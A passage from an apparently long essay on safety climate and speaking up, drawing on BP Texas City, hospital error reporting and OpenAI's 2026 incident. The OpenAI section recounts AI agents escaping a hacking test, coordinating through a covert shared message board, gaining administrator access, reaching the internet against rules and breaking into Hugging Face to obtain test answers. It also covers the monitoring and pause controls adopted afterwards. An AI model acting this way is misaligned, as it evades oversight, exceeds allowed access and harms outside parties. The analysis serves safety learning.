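| I can't challenge refinery management without fear | 43% | 41% | 32% | 22% |
| Workers don't bother to report minor incidents | 47% | 56% | 61% | 29% |
| My training did not make the risks clear | 35% | 42% | 39% | 17% |
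| Workers sometimes work around concerns instead of reporting them | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |

Operators were almost five times as likely as operations managers to say that production came first. But the two groups were about equally likely to say that workers sometimes worked around safety concerns. Managers seem to have known about the shortcuts without seeing the pressure that operators felt. This would make it easy for them to blame the shortcuts on individual attitudes, as they had in 2004.

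The gap was even wider at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, where 54% of operators but only 12% of operations managers disagreed that management put a high priority on process safety through actions rather than slogans. But a large gap between operators and managers is not inevitable at a refinery. At Cherry Point in Washington state, only 7% of operators and no operations managers doubted that managers cared more about fixing hazards than about blame.

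The Panel thought Cherry Point's staff might be overconfident and therefore less alert to danger. When the Panel's consultants criticised the long intervals between the refinery's relief valve tests, some managers quickly rejected the criticism, although BP's own auditors had raised similar concerns in 2002. A good safety climate like Cherry Point's can therefore coexist with too little perceived risk, whereas Texas City had a poor climate and a great deal of fear.

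The survey took place 14 months after the explosion, with no earlier round or other company for comparison. The accident had probably made some staff more critical. The slow restart of the Texas City refinery, which BP had closed before a hurricane in September 2005, may have made others more positive. Managers promised that no unit would start until everyone working on it was confident that it was safe, and they delayed some restarts over fairly minor problems. The survey's questions also covered priorities, reporting and training rather than the odds of a fire, so it measures safety climate much better than risk perception.

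Managers told the Panel that staff had begun to trust them more, but were unsure whether the change would last. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator fined BP $87 million for failing to fix many of the problems behind the explosion, according to PBS (2010). Four more workers had died in accidents at the refinery by then.

### Hindsight and the limits of one case

Employees answered the Telos survey before the explosion, so hindsight did not influence what they said. But the hindsight bias that Sandman describes may influence which of their remarks people quote. If the restart had gone well, people might have seen the survey as just another negative report about an old refinery.

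There were similar warnings at BP sites that did not explode. In 2004, BP's auditors reviewed 35 of its business units and found that tolerance of broken safety rules was widespread and that units did not understand or address major hazards. The Baker Panel later found some complacency about serious risks at all five of BP's US refineries. These weaknesses may make a disaster more likely, but most sites that have them will not have a disaster in any given year.

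The case is also poor evidence that BP's messages caused people to accept more risk. Staff learned what mattered to the company from its budget cuts, but those cuts also reduced training, staffing and maintenance, which made the refinery more dangerous whatever anyone believed. Better equipment could have kept the same workers safe without any change in their attitudes.

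## Hospital wards: reporting errors when the danger falls on patients

At Texas City, many of the people who feared an explosion worked near the equipment that might kill them. Hospital staff face some danger too, such as back injuries from lifting, but their mistakes mostly hurt patients. Hospitals are therefore a closer comparison for frontier AI developers, since most of the people an AI system could harm are outside the company. Much of the hospital research is about whether staff report errors, because managers can hardly correct an error that nobody mentions.

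### Why better-led wards showed more drug errors

A doctor prescribed heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient recovering from heart surgery. An evening nurse later found a bag of lidocaine hanging in its place. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six health professionals had shared responsibility for the care since the prescription. Amy Edmondson (1996) begins *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* with this case and asks whether some teams are better than others at catching such errors.

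Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units at two city teaching hospitals and expected the better-led ones to have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed or could have harmed a patient. Separately, Edmondson sent a survey about their units to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

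Rates of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. The rates were higher in units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly and in units with better working relationships (a rank correlation of 0.74 for each). The relation became slightly stronger after adjusting for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients do not explain it.

Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends both on how many errors staff make and on how willing they are to report them. Staff in the better-led units may have talked about their errors more freely. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the detected error rates, except for one unit. Harmful drug reactions that nobody could have prevented were unrelated to how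 staff rated their unit. If the better-led units had higher error rates only because they gave more drugs, these reactions might have been more common there too.

How each error was discovered also supports this explanation. Errors found only because staff volunteered them correlated with coaching at 0.79, compared with 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the chart review. But with only eight units, chance could easily produce that gap, and the correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Edmondson accepts that the study could not separate errors made from errors detected, so it can't show whether the open units were safer.

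### Psychological safety

Edmondson later called the belief behind this openness psychological safety. It is the belief, usually shared within a team, that people can ask questions, voice doubts and admit mistakes without being punished. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes how much it varied among the eight units. In the punitive units, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse said of a mistake, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the more open ones, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

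These differences existed between wards of the same hospital, and Edmondson attributes them largely to particular doctors and nurse managers. A hospital's good average score can therefore hide a ward where staff are afraid to speak up.

Psychological safety is different from safety climate. A nurse may believe that managers put patients' safety first, and therefore expect them to deal harshly with anyone who endangers a patient. That nurse would rate the safety climate highly but keep quiet about a mistake.

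A nurse who suspects that a dose is wrong has to judge both the danger to the patient and the personal risk of speaking up, such as angering a doctor or getting a mark on the nurse's record. A manager who welcomes questions reduces the personal risk but doesn't make the dose any safer. A team can therefore feel very safe speaking up and still underestimate how often patients are harmed, although people who hear about each other's mistakes are probably more likely to estimate this correctly.

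Punishment can also come from outside the hospital. After the nurse RaDonda Vaught mistakenly took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative and a patient died, a jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect. The patient-safety advocate Carole Hemmelgarn told Freakonomics that such prosecutions create silence, which is an informed opinion rather than a measured effect. The three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 also raise the question of whether punishment silences people.

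Hospitals can make staff feel safe without excusing everything. When Minneapolis Children's Hospitals and Clinics introduced blame-free reporting, it also told staff what it would still punish, such as reckless behaviour or alcohol use. Staff who know what will be punished have less reason to fear punishment for an honest mistake.

### How to read a rise in reports

In this invented example, two similar wards differ in how many errors they make and how many they report.

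| Per 1,000 patient days | Errors made | Share reported | Errors on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ward | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Fearful ward | 40 | 10% | 4 |

Staff on the fearful ward make twice as many errors but report only a quarter as many. If a new manager cuts the ward's errors to 30 and persuades staff to report half of them, reported errors rise from 4 to 15 even though patients are safer. A hospital director who sees only the reports might then fire the manager.

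Incident reports can miss most drug events. Relias Media's *Quality Talk* describes an 18-month comparison at LDS Hospital. Nurses' incident reports revealed 9 confirmed moderate or severe drug events, and an easier reporting system revealed 91. A computer search for warning signs, such as the use of an antidote, found 731, about 80 times as many as the incident reports.

The increase from 9 to 91 suggests that paperwork, as well as fear, stops people from reporting. Lack of time matters too. Anita Tucker observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals chosen for their good nursing. The nurses used a quick fix for 93% of failures, which were mostly problems such as missing supplies. They told someone who might be able to deal with the cause in only 7% of cases.

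A hospital can estimate how many errors go unreported by counting them in two independent ways. Suppose staff report 20 errors, chart reviewers find 30, and 6 are on both lists. The reviewers found 6 of the 20 reported errors, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all errors, the total is:

30 / 0.30 = 100

Staff therefore reported about 20% of the errors. If reports rise to 40 the next year and the reviewers again find 30 errors, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total is still 100. Staff have become twice as likely to report an error, and the ward is no more dangerous. The method underestimates the total if the same errors tend to be easy for both staff and reviewers to spot, as serious ones may be.

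A fall in reports can also be a bad sign. *“Just” Speaking Up Requires Increasing Psychological Safety* (Silva, Henricksen and colleagues, 2025) describes a children's hospital in Salt Lake City where reporting and engagement in safety culture both declined from 2020 to 2022. The hospital treated this as a problem and began teaching new employees and leaders about psychological safety.

### Whether a better climate means fewer errors

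Hofmann and Mark (2006) studied 1,127 nurses in 81 units at 42 US hospitals, a much larger sample than Edmondson's. Their measure of safety climate included open and constructive responses to errors. Units with a better safety climate had fewer medication errors, fewer urinary infections among patients and fewer back injuries among nurses. Safety climate was more strongly related to medication errors and back injuries in units whose patients had more complex needs.

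*The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reports regression coefficients of −1.51 for medication errors and −1.27 for urinary infections. The coefficients show the direction of the relation but do not translate directly into a number of errors prevented.

The result for medication errors is the opposite of Edmondson's, perhaps because the two studies counted errors differently. Infections are useful evidence because patients usually need treatment for them whether or not anybody admits a mistake. The back injuries suggest that harm to staff and harm to patients share some causes. For example, a well-staffed ward has more people to help with lifting and more time to check drugs.

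Vikan and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found that in 76% of them, a better safety culture was associated with fewer harmful events. However, seven of the studies relied on nurses' memory of how often harmful events happened, and nurses who like their ward may rate it highly and also remember fewer of these events.

Deaths are much harder to overlook, and studies of them are less encouraging. A study of 171 hospitals found no significant relation between safety culture and deaths within 30 days. In a study of 600 hospitals, climate did not predict deaths once the researchers accounted for nurses' working environment.

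A study of 62 emergency units in the same review comes closest to separating errors from harm. It covered 9,821 patient charts and found no significant relation between safety climate and preventable harm. But units with a better climate had 79% more intercepted near misses, which are errors caught before they reach the patient (rate ratio 1.79, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.03). Staff in those units may have caught more errors or been more willing to record them.

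Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern (2005), in *Safety climate in health care organizations*, surveyed 632 people in 46 hospital units about safety procedures, the flow of safety information, their managers' conduct and the priority of safety. The number of treatment errors had a curved relation to how detailed the procedures seemed, so more detail did not have the same effect at every level. The shape of the curve depended on how much priority staff thought safety had.

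The same researchers examined 21 units at one hospital and checked their results in 15 units at another. According to *Treatment Errors in Healthcare*, suitable procedures and frequent, clear safety information were associated with fewer errors only when managers practised safety themselves. Zohar's account would predict this result.

Even in that study, staff's openness may have affected the error count. Teuma Custo, Teuma Custo and Buttigieg (2019), in *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units*, point out that more safety information went with more errors there, and suggest that staff may have disclosed errors they would otherwise have covered up. But in their own survey of 215 intensive care staff in Malta, clearer information went with fewer incidents (*r* = −0.295, which accounts for about 9% of the variation).

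### Leaders who invite staff to speak up

Many employees at the Minneapolis hospitals did not believe medical errors were a problem there. Morath, the chief operating officer, responded by asking them to think about the past week rather than by arguing. She asked whether everything on their unit had been as safe as it could have been. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists then started coming to her office to ask what they could do. Her question seems to have raised their perception of risk by drawing on their own experience, though this is a single case without a comparison group.

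In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2025) ran a randomised trial at a global healthcare company. The trial included more than 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees, according to Englmaier. The researchers encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings with each team member. Some managers received a one-page guide to discussing the employee's needs and aspirations, and others received one focused on getting tasks done.

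Meetings about needs increased psychological safety, while meetings about tasks did so only in some teams. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety* reports that among teams that started with low scores, the two kinds of meeting improved scores by 19% and 14% compared with the control group. The trial is good evidence that managers can make people feel safer speaking up. Its surveys measured that feeling, but not whether anyone reported more errors or judged risks more accurately.

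*Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* (2026) reports that staff in a neonatal intensive care unit felt safer speaking up, and said they did so more often, when leaders shared information, asked for input and kept up a good rapport. The study was observational, so leaders may also have asked for more input from teams that were already talkative.

*A meta-analytic structural equation modeling analysis of the relationship between voice behavior* (2026), a broader analysis, reports a consistent result, with a correlation of 0.46 between speaking up and transformational leadership. This style, in which leaders try to inspire their staff, covers much more than inviting people to speak.

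Feeling safe may not be the main reason people speak up, though. In *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior* (2026), a survey at 13 Egyptian hospitals, nurses spoke up more under leaders who were willing to confront unsafe practices, but psychological safety did not significantly explain this link. Perhaps such leaders persuade nurses that speaking up will get problems fixed and is therefore worth the personal risk.

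The listener's sense of safety also matters. Weiss, Morrison and Szyld (2023), in *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe*, asked emergency nurses and doctors to evaluate a nurse who either did or did not speak up. Participants who felt psychologically safe were more likely to see speaking up as helpful to the team. Staff who feel less safe may therefore discount a colleague's warning.

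### When somebody else bears the harm

A nurse who skips the second check on a dose is in no physical danger, unlike a roofer who works too close to the edge, so self-protection gives the nurse little reason to be careful. The nurse, perhaps to finish a round on time, is accepting a risk on behalf of a patient who probably doesn't know about it. Fear of blame gives the nurse a selfish reason to avoid errors, but also a reason to hide them. This reasoning is an inference, because none of these studies tested whether staff accept more risk for patients than for themselves. Hofmann and Mark counted harm to both nurses and patients but did not measure how much risk nurses would accept for either.

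Professional duty may take the place of self-protection. A nurse who hurts their own back grabbing a falling patient has accepted more risk for themselves than for the patient. But duty can also make mistakes more shameful and so harder to admit. In Edmondson's most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". The studies did not measure how much duty makes up for the missing self-interest, and duty may be a weaker substitute at a company whose staff never meet the people they could harm.

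Staff may also learn less from experience when they rarely see the harm. Suppose a ward gives 300 doses a day, and skipping the second check adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm to each dose. If everyone skips it, about one patient a year comes to harm:

300 × 365 / 100,000 ≈ 1.1

If 30 nurses share the work equally, each will cause such harm about once in 27 years, and may not learn of it if the patient has since moved to another ward. Almost everything a nurse sees will suggest that the check is unnecessary. If all 30 tell each other about their errors, they will hear of about one case a year. Open reporting could therefore help nurses judge the risk more accurately, although the studies of reporting did not test this.

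Doctors who read mammograms face a similar problem with delay, since a missed tumour may not be found until much later. Even experts miss some, so a single miss is weak evidence of a doctor's skill. At Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, the radiology chief, Kim Adcock, used years of patient records to show each doctor whether their error rate was within the acceptable range. Doctors could also re-examine the X-rays they had misread to look for what they had missed.

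## OpenAI in 2026: early warnings, an escape and three dismissals

In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, were testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Some of these agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. As on a hospital ward, the decisions also put people at risk who hadn't made them, and some of the decision-makers' colleagues had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

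In August, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which includes a timeline of what staff noticed and decided. The account is the company's own, although it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings. The report focuses on technical lessons, so it covers what people did better than why they did it.

### Who noticed what

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board where agents could leave notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

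On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call response staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents kept using the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. By the end of 6 July they had blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

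Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test.

OpenAI did not yet know this. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Its staff apparently saw OpenAI as a possible victim. They did not find evidence that OpenAI's agents might be the attackers until 20 July, after another alert.

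### Where the information stopped

According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and the other team had seen it in use almost six weeks earlier.

OpenAI says these things "were not apparent" to the leaders. Perhaps nobody told them, in which case staff needed a duty to pass the information on. Or perhaps the message board appeared in an incident log as a minor detail, and somebody needed to explain why it mattered.

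An invented example shows why it mattered. Suppose the company runs 100 tests one after another, and the agent in each has a 1% chance of finding a way out by itself. If the agents can't communicate, about one of the 100 will get out on average. Now suppose that any agent that finds a way out leaves a note that all the later ones can use. The average number that get out is then:

100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

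A manager who knew the odds for a single agent but didn't know about the notes would underestimate the number of escapes by a factor of about 37. Learning about the message board should completely change the manager's estimate, but finding one more flaw would barely affect it.

There were also reasons to expect more attempts after the restart. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When a task seemed impossible, agents looked for another way to get the answer. OpenAI also found that training had made the main model involved more likely to probe its surroundings, because doing so sometimes earned it a reward. Blocking one route therefore did little to reduce the agents' tendency to look for others.

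OpenAI established much of this only after the break-in, so the leaders could not have known all of it on 6 July. But two groups of staff already knew about the message board, which was a strong clue.

The problem was difficult partly because it did not clearly belong to any one team. A security specialist might recognise an intrusion but see nothing remarkable in agents exchanging notes, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, might notice the notes but never see the network alert. OpenAI accepts that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and plans to specify which teams must respond and who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

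### A near miss or too little information

The events of 27 June and 5 July look like near misses. Agents had broken through controls, but as far as the responders knew, nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed. In the experiments on near misses, people who learned of one tended to feel safer and choose the riskier option. If OpenAI's staff reacted the same way, the quick repair on 5 and 6 July may have reassured them that they could handle whatever the agents did.

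The repair seemed to work at first. At about midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed. NASA's engineers had been similarly reassured when a good flight followed a bad one. OpenAI's agents then got out again by exploiting a different, previously unknown weakness.

For the leaders, though, lack of information is the better-supported explanation. Everyone at NASA knew about the foam, and the mistake was in how they interpreted it. OpenAI's leaders, by the company's account, lacked one of the most important facts. The repair may also have reassured them, but no published evidence shows that it did.

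The on-call staff on 27 June, by contrast, did know about the message board. OpenAI reports their advice but not their reasons. They may have thought the danger was small (risk perception), or they may have thought it was serious and accepted it so that the test could finish (risk tolerance).

The setting may have made the alert seem less serious. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out how well the models could hack, so staff expected to see hacking. People worry less about signs of an intruder during a hacking test than they would on an ordinary office network. This is reasonable up to a point, but it makes it harder to notice when the agents have switched from attacking their assigned targets to attacking the company's own systems.

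The decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, however, staff correctly traced the activity and then let the test continue, so "missed" doesn't describe that day very well.

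OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were harmless, which one would need to know to judge their decision fairly. If on-call staff had investigated 50 alerts from hacking tests that summer and 49 were harmless, letting a test continue would have been a normal decision that turned out badly. The decision is harder to excuse if this was the only alert of its kind.

The internet access in May is easier to judge because OpenAI had forbidden it in those tests. Staff could see that a rule had been broken without knowing what would happen in July.

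### Warnings that did reach executives

At least one earlier warning reached senior executives. *The New York Times* reported in September that two employees had emailed them months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The reporters saw the messages and concluded that executives had ignored them, according to The Straits Times' republished version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told the employees that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

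OpenAI's reply, in the summary printed with the story, is that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

The emails are good evidence that the employees gave a warning, because the reporters read them, but weaker evidence of what the executives thought. An executive who answers a safety warning by talking about the schedule may agree that the danger is real but accept it to meet the release date. Or the executive may think the employees are exaggerating and mention the schedule only because it seems more pressing.

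Either way, the two employees probably learned much the same lesson about priorities, since they had raised a safety problem with the most powerful people in the company and received a reply about speed. If they told their colleagues, others may have decided that a similar email was not worth sending.

OpenAI's own report gives some support to their warning. The company already had a system for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces as it works. But it used the system mainly for agents that wrote code for its staff, and much less for research work such as training and testing. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended the monitoring to training and testing. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

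This does not prove that the executives were wrong to set the warning aside at the time. Companies receive many warnings, and reporters are much more likely to write about those that came before a disaster. It is also unclear whether the two employees wanted the kind of monitoring that OpenAI later introduced.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI also changed what it expects people to do after an alert, because more monitoring would not have been enough by itself. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff received an alert and understood much of what it meant, but the test continued.

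The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring system has a separate target of notifying staff within 30 minutes, so an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause.

Under the rule, staff need a reason to continue a test, whereas before they seem to have needed a reason to stop one. In another invented example, three people take turns on call. One stops a test if the chance that an alert is real is above 5%, another if it is above 20%, and the third if it is above 40%. An alert comes in that all three would consider 10% likely to be real. Without the rule, only the first person would stop the test, so the outcome depends on who is on call. With the rule, whoever is on call has to pause the test, because none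 of the three can show that the alert is false.

The rule thus replaces each person's risk tolerance with a written default. It may also make pausing less awkward, because somebody who stops a colleague's test can point to the rule instead of having to defend their own judgement to an annoyed team.

A company might want such a default because people inside it don't bear all of the harm. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and a break-in would cost $20 million, of which the company itself would lose $2 million. A pause that prevents the break-in is worth its cost when the chance of a break-in is above:

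50,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.25%

If responders count only the company's losses, the threshold rises to 50,000 / 2,000,000 = 2.5%. They would then let a test with a 1% chance of a break-in continue, even though pausing would be better if outsiders' losses were included. OpenAI's rule leaves less room for this mistake because it sets the acceptable risk from a serious alert close to zero until the doubt is resolved.

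The rule is less effective against mistaken perception. A responder who is wrongly certain that an alert is false can still let the work continue. People may also become quicker to declare alerts false after pausing many times for false alarms.

The rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June. The alert was true, because agents really were moving through the network. Staff had only explained it, but a tired responder could easily confuse explaining an alert with showing that it is false. The rule also applies only to the most serious alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. Somebody has to decide which alerts those are, much as NASA's managers had to decide whether a loss of foam was an "in-flight anomaly".

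By 7 July, OpenAI had already taken the service offline and rebuilt it, and had to decide whether to start testing again. The rule would not have settled that either, because a rule about pausing does not specify how sure people must be before they restart. OpenAI plans to name who can approve a restart, but that leaves open how much evidence they should require.

### From personal judgement to automatic stops

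Later rules left the person on call even less discretion. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that teams should have to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.

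*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives more detail on the guidelines. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. Another member of the team has to look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent report, which the people in charge of the training have to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

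The dissent report could help with the problem the two employees faced. Their email was voluntary, and executives could set it aside. When criticism is part of someone's job, disagreeing is less of a personal risk, and the other side can't simply ignore the objection. But a colleague who has to write a dissent report for every training run might come to treat it as a formality. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so it is too early to know whether the reports help.

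The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case, and this counts in the leader's performance review. At Texas City, staff completed fewer process safety actions after BP stopped counting them towards bonuses. OpenAI has instead added an incentive for safety work, although a leader whose review depends on a clean record may also have a reason to play down incidents.

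On 18 November, OpenAI described further controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When someone orders a research job to halt, the model's output should stop within 35 seconds. The 30 minutes allowed for judging an alert is about 50 times as long, so most of the delay would now come from people deciding what to do.

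Under the internet rule, nobody has to decide whether the access matters. In May, by contrast, a team saw agents on the internet and the tests continued. An automatic stop works regardless of how dangerous staff think something is or how much risk they would accept, like the switch that cuts a machine's power when its guard is open. But it protects only against dangers its designers thought of, so people still have to notice the others.

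OpenAI had also followed a written commitment over the summer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company judged an unreleased model, Astra, to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk and paused development, as its internal policy required at that level. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but admitted that the break-in had made them more urgent.

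This was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety. On Zohar's account, staff should learn more from the pause than from speeches, because the company lost two weeks of work. However, the pause followed a written commitment, so it revealed less about executives' own priorities than one they had chosen freely would have. Staff could still see that the company would keep such a commitment even when doing so delayed its work.

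### What the policy on raising concerns promises

OpenAI already had written rules for staff who wanted to raise an alarm. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, encourages them to report any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff are normally expected to discuss the concern with colleagues first, but they can also take it to the compliance team or use a reporting line that lets them stay anonymous.

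The compliance team then checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It can refer the concern to senior leaders, an internal group of safety leaders or a committee of the board. This procedure suits the problem of early July, when on-call staff knew something that leaders did not. It is less useful to an employee whose managers understand the danger and accept it, because the right people may already be making an informed decision. The policy includes a warning that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

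The policy also sets target response times for reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, but not for concerns about AI safety. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

The policy bans retaliation, which it defines as any adverse action taken against people because they used their rights under the policy, or to discourage them or others from raising concerns in good faith. Whether a dismissal counts as retaliation therefore depends on OpenAI's motive. If OpenAI dismisses a researcher who has criticised its safety work, an outsider who sees only the dismissal can't tell whether the company was retaliating for the criticism or disciplining the researcher for something else, such as a data breach.

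Staff may also report concerns to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. The policy's examples are government bodies, such as regulators, the police, Congress and California's attorney general. They do not include journalists or independent evaluators. Elsewhere, the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, along with improper access to company systems.

For most employees these rules are compatible. They are harder to apply for a researcher whose job is to share information with an outside evaluator, because the policy does not explain what counts as authorised. That question became important in October.

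### Three dismissals

On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to review the incident. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, which OpenAI had featured in its guidelines three days earlier.

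The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not say what the violations were.

A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they acted in good faith and within the norms of the time. They also deny leaking information to the press about a technique that could make models harder to monitor. Each of them gives a different account of what led to the dismissal:

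- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The investigation had no precedent, according to the letter, and the company was still working out its policies while it went on.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning easy to monitor. The letter says that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
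- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but they failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

On 9 October, OpenAI responded that a thorough investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called it a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni, however, believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The company also sent staff an internal memo, according to Forlini, so colleagues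 may have received a fuller explanation than the public.

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear, and documents could largely settle that. Written limits on what Korbak could tell METR would strengthen OpenAI's case if he received them before he spoke to METR, and his case if OpenAI wrote them only afterwards. The January policy supports OpenAI to the extent that it plainly forbids unauthorised disclosure, but it does not specify what staff may tell an evaluator the company has brought in.

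Fear of punishment can stop hospital staff from admitting mistakes, and Wang's account raises the same concern about OpenAI. If the company dismissed her over an error she had promptly reported, her colleagues would have a reason to keep quiet about theirs. They would have less reason to do so if there were other violations, as the company alleges.

### Whether colleagues became afraid to speak

Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, made former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns or work with outside experts as they used to. This claim about psychological safety could be true even if OpenAI acted properly.

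Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that the company punishes people for raising concerns. Such a company would dismiss three safety researchers in an average year with a probability of 30%, and any other company with a probability of 5%. After the dismissals, the employee should put the chance at:

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 40%

This employee still thinks the company probably does not punish people for speaking up. But a 40% chance that it does may be enough to make someone with a mortgage or a work visa keep a doubt to themselves, even though their judgement of the danger from AI would not have changed.

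A specific explanation can limit the damage. If OpenAI told its staff that someone had sent a particular kind of file to a particular kind of recipient, people who never do that could stop worrying. If it says only that someone broke the rules on sensitive information, anyone who talks to outside researchers may wonder whether they have too. The hospital in Minneapolis that introduced blame-free reporting dealt with this by telling staff what it would still punish. The three researchers ask for a similarly clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

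OpenAI may have good reasons for giving few details in public, such as protecting the former employees' privacy or its own position in case they sue. But those reasons would not reassure colleagues much unless the company gave them more details in private.

The evidence for the different claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | Both sides agree |
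| OpenAI bans retaliation and unauthorised disclosure | The January policy |
| The three broke clear rules | OpenAI's statements, without published details; the three deny it |
| OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first | Balesni's belief; OpenAI denies it |
| Colleagues became afraid to speak | The three researchers' letter, with no survey of staff |

The researchers worked closely with the people they describe and may well have heard from them. But the researchers had already left and were in a dispute with the company, and frightened colleagues were probably more likely than contented ones to contact them. Forlini writes that controversy about the dismissals seemed to continue among staff, which suggests that many of them cared and that at least some were still willing to argue.

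Before the letter appeared, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development. This shows that many staff were willing to take a public position on safety, but it is weak evidence that they would report a problem on their own team, because signing with hundreds of others is much less risky than objecting alone.

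## Anthropic in 2026: leaders who say the risk is high

The leaders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, say openly that they think AI is dangerous. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He has continued to build more capable models. No published study measures how employees are affected by a leader who warns of the danger while 
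building the technology at Anthropic. The events of 2026 support some guesses, but also show that such guesses could easily be wrong.

### From a joint letter to a delayed model

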